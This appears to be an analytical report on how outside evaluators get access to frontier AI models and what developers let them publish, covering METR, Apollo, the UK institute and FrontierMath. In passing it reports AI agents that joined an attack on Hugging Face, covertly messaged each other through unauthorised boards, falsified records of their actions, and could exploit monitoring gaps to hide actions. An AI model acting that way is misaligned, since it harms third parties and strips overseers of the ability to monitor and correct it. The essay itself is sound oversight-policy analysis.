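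An evaluator that specialises in testing models before release needs developers to keep inviting it back to stay in business, or at least relevant. It may soften its claims, and it may also choose a familiar test over one that might delay the launch. That choice may be sensible on its own, and the evaluator's report could be completely honest about the tests it ran.

Evaluators also have a reason to report problems, because one that never finds any will lose credibility, and a developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody trusts. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and developers kept giving it new models, so unwelcome findings do not always end a relationship. But the institute is a government body with its own budget, and its experience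 may be a poor guide to how a small nonprofit would fare.

### When a government controls access

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, but for most of its first three years voluntary agreements were enough to get access. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

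On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

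ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that by 9 September the institute had also published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had excluded every organisation outside the United States from access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests that it was not retaliating against the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made the restriction clear at the time of release. According to a Greek news report, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

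Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

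Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes the request as covering these models. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

It is also uncertain whether the request caused the Mythos 5.1 exclusion. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. The US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. Yet the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. US officials may have already finished with Astra,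 or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

The official's stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious reason when a model can break into a well-defended network, and it does not imply that anyone wanted to hide a finding. Formally, the request only changed the order in which the two governments tested a model. But if evaluators get a week before release and the US review takes the whole week, the British institute cannot test the model until it is out, and its findings would come too late to influence the release.

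Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that some British officials feared a more lasting change in which Washington alone would review the most advanced models. The Trump administration had also declined to publish its framework for AI security, despite a joint request from groups on the left and right. Without the framework, outsiders would have trouble judging which problems a US review could rule out when it found none.

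The White House soon changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

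## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An evaluator that wants more than public access to a model usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement that also governs what the evaluator may publish. Some agreements let the developer change or block any sentence of the evaluator's report, while others only let it point out mistakes.

### Five kinds of publication terms

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it hid its mistakes in 12 of 200 tasks. The developer also let the evaluator read internal messages, which show that staff noticed the behavior a month earlier. The table lists five possible terms, from most to least developer control, and what the evaluator could still publish of this hypothetical finding under each.

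| Term | What the developer can remove | What the public might read |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | Everything | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Approval of the whole text | Any sentence, including the conclusion | Whatever wording both sides accept, or no report at all |
| Approval of non-public facts | Anything the evaluator learned through its special access | That the model sometimes hides mistakes, if the evaluator can show this without the developer's material |
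| Redaction on stated grounds | Only facts that fit an agreed reason, such as protecting trade secrets | The 12 cases and what staff knew, but perhaps no details of the model's training |
| Comment without veto | Nothing | The full finding, with any corrections the evaluator accepts |

Developers and evaluators often combine these terms. For example, an evaluator may write a report that only the developer sees, then a public one under looser rules.

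The right to approve non-public facts can give a developer almost as much power as the right to approve the whole text. In this example the model is unreleased and the messages are internal, so if the developer refused approval, the evaluator would have nothing to publish. Once the model was released, the evaluator could repeat the 200 tasks on the public version but still couldn't mention the messages.

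### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR's agreements are the best-documented series of this kind because METR describes its publication terms in much of its recent work. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

According to METR, it and OpenAI informally understood that this team would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions about risk. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, and it later had the same right with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without OpenAI's approval, METR could publish only the parts that relied on access the public had by then.

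METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said the same about GPT-5 and listed what METR had removed: details of a questionnaire about the model, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI.

Even when an evaluator can publish its conclusions, confidentiality can prevent readers from checking a step in the argument. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It set an upper limit of 20 hours on their time horizon, partly by guessing that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days before release. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information about this, and METR wrote that it believed the 20-hour limit was justified. Readers can follow the calculation, but they have to trust METR about that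 information.

These cases have not seriously tested the informal understanding. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk in the areas it examined, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had little reason to block either conclusion, so its conduct is a poor guide to how it would treat a draft that called a model too dangerous to release.

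### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the redactions by four criteria:

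- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. They were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information.

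METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redactions, about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate.

Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a mutual confidentiality agreement, but it made no changes. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire, and at first only a small group of METR staff could discuss the material. METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4. If evaluators need a developer's permission to compare notes, they could miss a finding that depends on combining their results.

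The review still included one fact that did not flatter Anthropic. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic let METR publish this, which counts in its favour, but only a little, because Anthropic had already discussed the issue in a system card.

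An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but the public could not see some of METR's original objections.

METR's later reviews give readers more of this history. In March 2026, METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, again after seeing an unredacted text. It released two versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences between them. In May, METR (2026) did the same with a review of Anthropic's arguments about AI that automates AI research. The second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), draws on a copy of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public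 one.

### The May 2026 pilot

In February 2026, METR started a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

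For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft for information only, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

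METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. It also explained why the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

Any company could withdraw for any reason, without a public announcement, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left.

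The exit option also gave the companies some leverage, because a company that disliked its private report could withdraw, and METR would lose much of its evidence about that company. METR would have been aware of this possibility even if no company threatened to withdraw. METR says it offered the option partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers.

Companies that stayed could remove any non-public information about themselves or ask METR to present it anonymously. METR says it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting these redactions. METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it made the report less useful for judging which of them was managing the risks best.

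METR also sometimes chose to leave out unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful author might drop such claims. By METR's account, it did not drop well-supported claims just because a company would dislike them.

But METR gives these omissions as an example of how its relationships with the companies affected its decisions. This suggests that it might have kept some of the claims if it had not needed the companies' cooperation again. The report could also become too favourable if METR applied a lower standard to flattering claims. For example, if it had five flattering and five unflattering claims, all weak, and dropped only the unflattering ones, each omission would be defensible, but the report would make the companies look better than the evidence warranted.

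METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on what it published, but this assurance doesn't cover anything METR left out.

A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right about access, but not about money. In August 2026, METR announced in *Updates*, its list of publications, that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much funding, METR could lose a developer's goodwill without running short of money, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an internal model.

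The pilot's terms did not become standard for METR's other work. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had the right to approve a whole METR report, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. They worked there for six days in total.

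Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed from the start to let them report the general scope and conditions of their work, but could redact any other non-public information.

This gave OpenAI less formal power than approval of the whole text would have, but the practical difference was small because the investigators relied almost entirely on non-public evidence: the agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with OpenAI researchers. In the May pilot, METR could also draw on tests of public models and published system cards.

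The investigators marked several redactions in the text and usually gave intellectual property as the reason. OpenAI removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

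Paraphrases are weaker evidence than direct quotes because, when an agent's reasoning is ambiguous, its exact words may help a reader decide whether it knew it was doing something forbidden. The investigators put each paraphrase in special brackets and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers can therefore see which passages to treat with caution, but they cannot check them against the original words.

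OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and Wijk and colleagues responded by correcting the report and editing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. By contrast, METR said OpenAI's review had not led it to change the tone of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The edits to Wijk and colleagues' report may have made it fairer or milder, but readers cannot tell which without the earlier draft.

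The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates, and said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used to communicate, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

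METR had previously published a list of topics that an investigation of this kind could cover. Three of them fell outside the agreement:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it.

The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues report in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

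Wijk and colleagues also say that they wanted to keep METR's working relationships with developers and knew that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Both concerns made them more cautious in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The second concern is partly valid. If a developer can refuse an investigation, an investigator who demands full editorial freedom may get no access. But the same reasoning would apply after every incident, however serious, so an investigator who always accepts it may never ask for better terms.

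Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how to judge the arrangement behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One wrote that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that nobody should call the report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first data was insufficient.

The published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. Besides the attack, Wijk and colleagues describe agents researching how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some falsified entries. OpenAI could have tried to redact these findings but did not. It had less to gain from hiding the attack, however, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

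OpenAI used the investigators' work in its own account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, where it told readers that METR and Redwood would publish an "independent report". OpenAI could review the investigators' report, but they did not see OpenAI's before publication and so had no chance to correct it. Checking its claims was also outside their scope.

### What a redaction statement covers

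The Hugging Face report begins with a "redaction summary statement" that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. The May pilot has a similar statement covering all four companies.

Evaluators should be able to state whether they saw the information a developer removed and whether they think their conclusions hold without it. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the developer removed a trivial detail or the strongest evidence in the report. Such a statement may also discourage excessive redaction. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on how to describe each gap. If they had failed to agree about an important one, the investigators would have said so in their statement.

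The evaluator still has to decide what counts as important. Suppose the developer in the example at the start of this section removes the figure of 12 in 200 and the worst transcript. The evaluator's conclusion that the model sometimes hides its mistakes would still be true, so the evaluator could honestly state that the developer had removed nothing important to that conclusion. But a hospital considering the model would want to know whether it hides mistakes in 6% of tasks or 0.1%.

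In the May pilot, the companies also removed details that supported METR's main claims. METR called these "interesting pieces of color" but does not say what they were. It qualified the statement only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It therefore did not qualify the statement for these removals or mention them elsewhere in the report.

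A redaction statement covers only information the evaluator has seen. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it provided were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The investigators' statement could not cover records OpenAI never gave them, questions outside the agreed scope, or any claims they had softened themselves.

Readers of Anthropic's 2025 report had more information, because they could see where each gap was, read Anthropic's general reasons, and compare those reasons with METR's assessment. METR wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments.

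### FrontierMath and undisclosed terms

Readers can judge METR's agreements only because METR was allowed to describe them. An evaluator's right to tell the public the conditions and limits it worked under is called meta-transparency. The research organisation Epoch AI did not fully have that right in November 2024, when it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models.

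*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement in the benchmark. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement of FrontierMath, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself.

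Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in the 20 December version, which *bruce's Shortform* quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, but still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

In January 2025 a LessWrong discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had restricted what Epoch could disclose. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as writing that Epoch should have made transparency with the mathematicians who supplied problems "a non-negotiable part" of the agreement.

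Epoch later put less of the blame on the contract. The contract barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, but it did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch admits that many of them did not know. Epoch also did not explain OpenAI's access to the answers when it announced the partnership in December, and it does not say that the contract prevented it from doing so.

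The safeguards were also weaker than some readers may have thought. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. He described the separate set of problems as an extra safeguard, but bruce pointed out that this set did not exist yet. Epoch later confirmed that it was still finishing the set.

Under the contract, Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the score, so OpenAI could not suppress a bad result. But until OpenAI gave permission, Epoch could not tell readers that OpenAI, whose models it tested, had paid for the test. Other researchers could not easily check the scores, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

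FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but a developer could put the same clause in a contract for a safety evaluation. After the criticism, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. By then OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems.

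## What did the promise of employee-level access deliver in 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic signed such an agreement with METR in October. OpenAI signed narrower ones with four organisations in November, and by early December it was arguing publicly with one of them, Apollo Research, over what Apollo would be able to examine.

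### The September pledges

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds to a warning, which an evaluator can't learn by prompting the model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to do this work itself.

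According to Semafor, Anthropic said on 9 September that it would give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development. His plan began with embedded evaluators, who he pledged would be free of Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge the same day and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

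"Employee-level access" is open to interpretation, because few employees of a large company can see everything. Mother Jones quotes a more usable standard from METR, which suggested in October that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. By this standard, an evaluator studying whether a model hides its mistakes should see what the developer's own safety researchers would see when studying the same problem, including the training code.

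### The negotiations over publication

On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

Reuters followed this up two days later in an article that CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. One person familiar with earlier dealings said the two sides kept getting stuck because a company may regard a fact as crucial intellectual property when an evaluator needs it to judge how risky a model is. Another said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Both were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how far Anthropic moved, or whether it did so because of the negotiations, the coming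 press coverage or something else.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the agreement between them. The proposal included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

### Anthropic's agreements

Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French account of the announcement, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive,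 provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, meaning the internal design of the network. The first two exceptions are unsurprising, but withholding the architecture is more troublesome because it can affect how easily anyone can supervise a model. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers, later dismissed by OpenAI, had warned the company about new designs that could speed up progress but make systems harder to understand or control. A model might, for example, do more of its reasoning in internal values that nobody can read as text. METR could notice that the chain of thought had become less informative, but without knowing the design it might not find out why, or whether the next model would be worse.

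Anthropic says that architectural details carry a high risk of leaking, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. This fear is reasonable, because a competitor might profit from a single sentence about a new design, whereas a training log is of little use to anyone who cannot copy it. Anthropic also says that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic decides whether the stakes are high enough, and METR may not know enough about a design to ask about it.

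METR has also accepted an internal barrier to protect Anthropic's information. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
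| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may have good reason to check the review closely, since a careless detail could help someone build a weapon, but that doesn't justify a right of approval over the whole review. Anthropic could instead ask SecureBio to remove dangerous details, as its agreement with METR allows for other sensitive information. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

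In September Anthropic also announced that it was working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The agreement would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Reuters did not report which tier Faculty belongs to, but Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. By October Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

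Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not pick its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and was not legally required to choose anyone.

Still, the agreement gives METR much more than an earlier placement did. In that placement, one METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched (METR, 2026). Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. Under the October agreement, three researchers work inside the company on two occasions, and METR has a right to publish its conclusions.

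Anthropic came close to giving METR what Amodei had promised, apart from the exception for architectures. It has not extended the promise to SecureBio, which still needs permission to publish. There is little evidence yet of how the METR agreement works when METR and Anthropic disagree. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as promising that its report on the embedded work will describe "the scope, access, and other limitations". A public objection to a redaction, or a harsh finding that Anthropic let stand, would be better evidence than the agreement's terms alone.

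### OpenAI's four agreements

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which OpenAI and other companies accepted independent assessments. The blogger thezvi noticed that OpenAI's post did not mention Altman's pledge, and thought the company was retreating to the weaker commitment.

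Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months investigating "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI wants Apollo to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring subversion out.
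- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo will do this in two stages, publishing one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors had flagged. It also promised Apollo computing power and contact with researchers who could explain the material.

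For its work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, METR can sample checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing, along with the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it can look beyond the failures OpenAI already suspects. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work was narrower than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

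Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It can use selected models, test results and supporting documents, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the tests missed a serious problem in one of those models, Transluce could not tell the public. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. That could reveal more, because a company can run excellent tests and still ignore the results.

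Goodfire's analysis is useful, but it was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles research done for a client more than an outside check. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest in buying the company. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods".

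None of the four is supposed to check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Thezvi considers this check the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's agreement does allow METR to report on the company's practices. An evaluator at OpenAI might establish that a monitor can detect a model hiding its mistakes but never learn whether staff responded to the alarms.

### How the terms differ

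METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are the closest comparison, since each covers a team of six.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, apart from the three exceptions | Code, data, checkpoints and records for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
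| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised may discuss confidential matters |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Meta-transparency | METR can describe its access and its limits, and dispute redactions | Apollo can describe its conditions and limits, and how redactions affect its conclusions |

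METR's agreement lets it use Anthropic's internal systems unless an exception applies, whereas Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it use only what the agreed scope includes. If METR finds an unexpected problem in a model it hadn't planned to study, it can probably keep investigating. In the same situation, Apollo may first have to ask OpenAI to widen the scope.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they might be unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because a transcript can both embarrass OpenAI and contain a trade secret. Apollo would then have to argue about OpenAI's motive for withholding it, possibly without having seen it.

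The same difficulty affects redaction. Anthropic can remove only certain categories of material, while OpenAI mainly needs an acceptable reason. It will usually have one, because nearly everything Apollo sees inside OpenAI will be confidential. Apollo's protection is that it can tell readers how much missing evidence weakens a conclusion.

OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised this in an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed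 to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could have read staff conversations.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list. It also pointed out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A list may help OpenAI track who has discussed a secret with an outsider. It is less useful for finding problems that managers don't know about, because the person who noticed one may be a junior engineer whom nobody thought to include. That engineer could still approach Apollo, but OpenAI would find out before the conversation became useful.

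Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team. The approval could be an ordinary security check, like the one a new employee goes through. It could also let OpenAI exclude its best-informed critics, and an evaluator that expects an objection may not propose them. The published accounts of Anthropic's agreement with METR leave out who chose the six researchers.

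### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff noticed a model hiding its mistakes a month before they told anyone outside the team. Apollo could search the monitoring records for the first warning. If the date matched the engineer's account, Apollo could publish the finding based on those records, subject to redaction. If it found no warning, or did not have access to the records, it would need OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

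This rule is defensible because the engineer might have confused two models or repeated a rumour, and quoting the remark in a report would give it more authority than it deserved. A formal attestation is also stronger evidence than a casual remark, because OpenAI would have to answer for it if it proved false.

But the rule is most restrictive when an employee is the only source. Written evidence often exists for facts a company meant to record. It is less likely to exist for the things evaluators interview people to learn, such as a decision made in a meeting or a worry someone chose not to write down.

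Asking for an attestation may also expose the employee. If only two engineers knew about the delay, OpenAI could easily work out who had told Apollo. Formal conversations leave a record, according to Infobae. An employee who remembers that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over contacts with an outsider might say nothing, even if OpenAI would never punish anyone for an authorised conversation.

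Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. A report listing five declined attestations would make OpenAI look bad, and readers would ask what they concerned. OpenAI could more easily explain away a single refusal, especially if Apollo could describe its subject only in general terms.

How often Apollo will need this procedure depends on how much access it has. With broad access to records, it could verify much of what employees told it, but with records from only one part of training, it would have to rely on OpenAI for almost everything else.

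### What OpenAI's pilots add

OpenAI's terms look better than those of its previous arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on the premises and their OpenAI devices never left the site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, another Reuters article, reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

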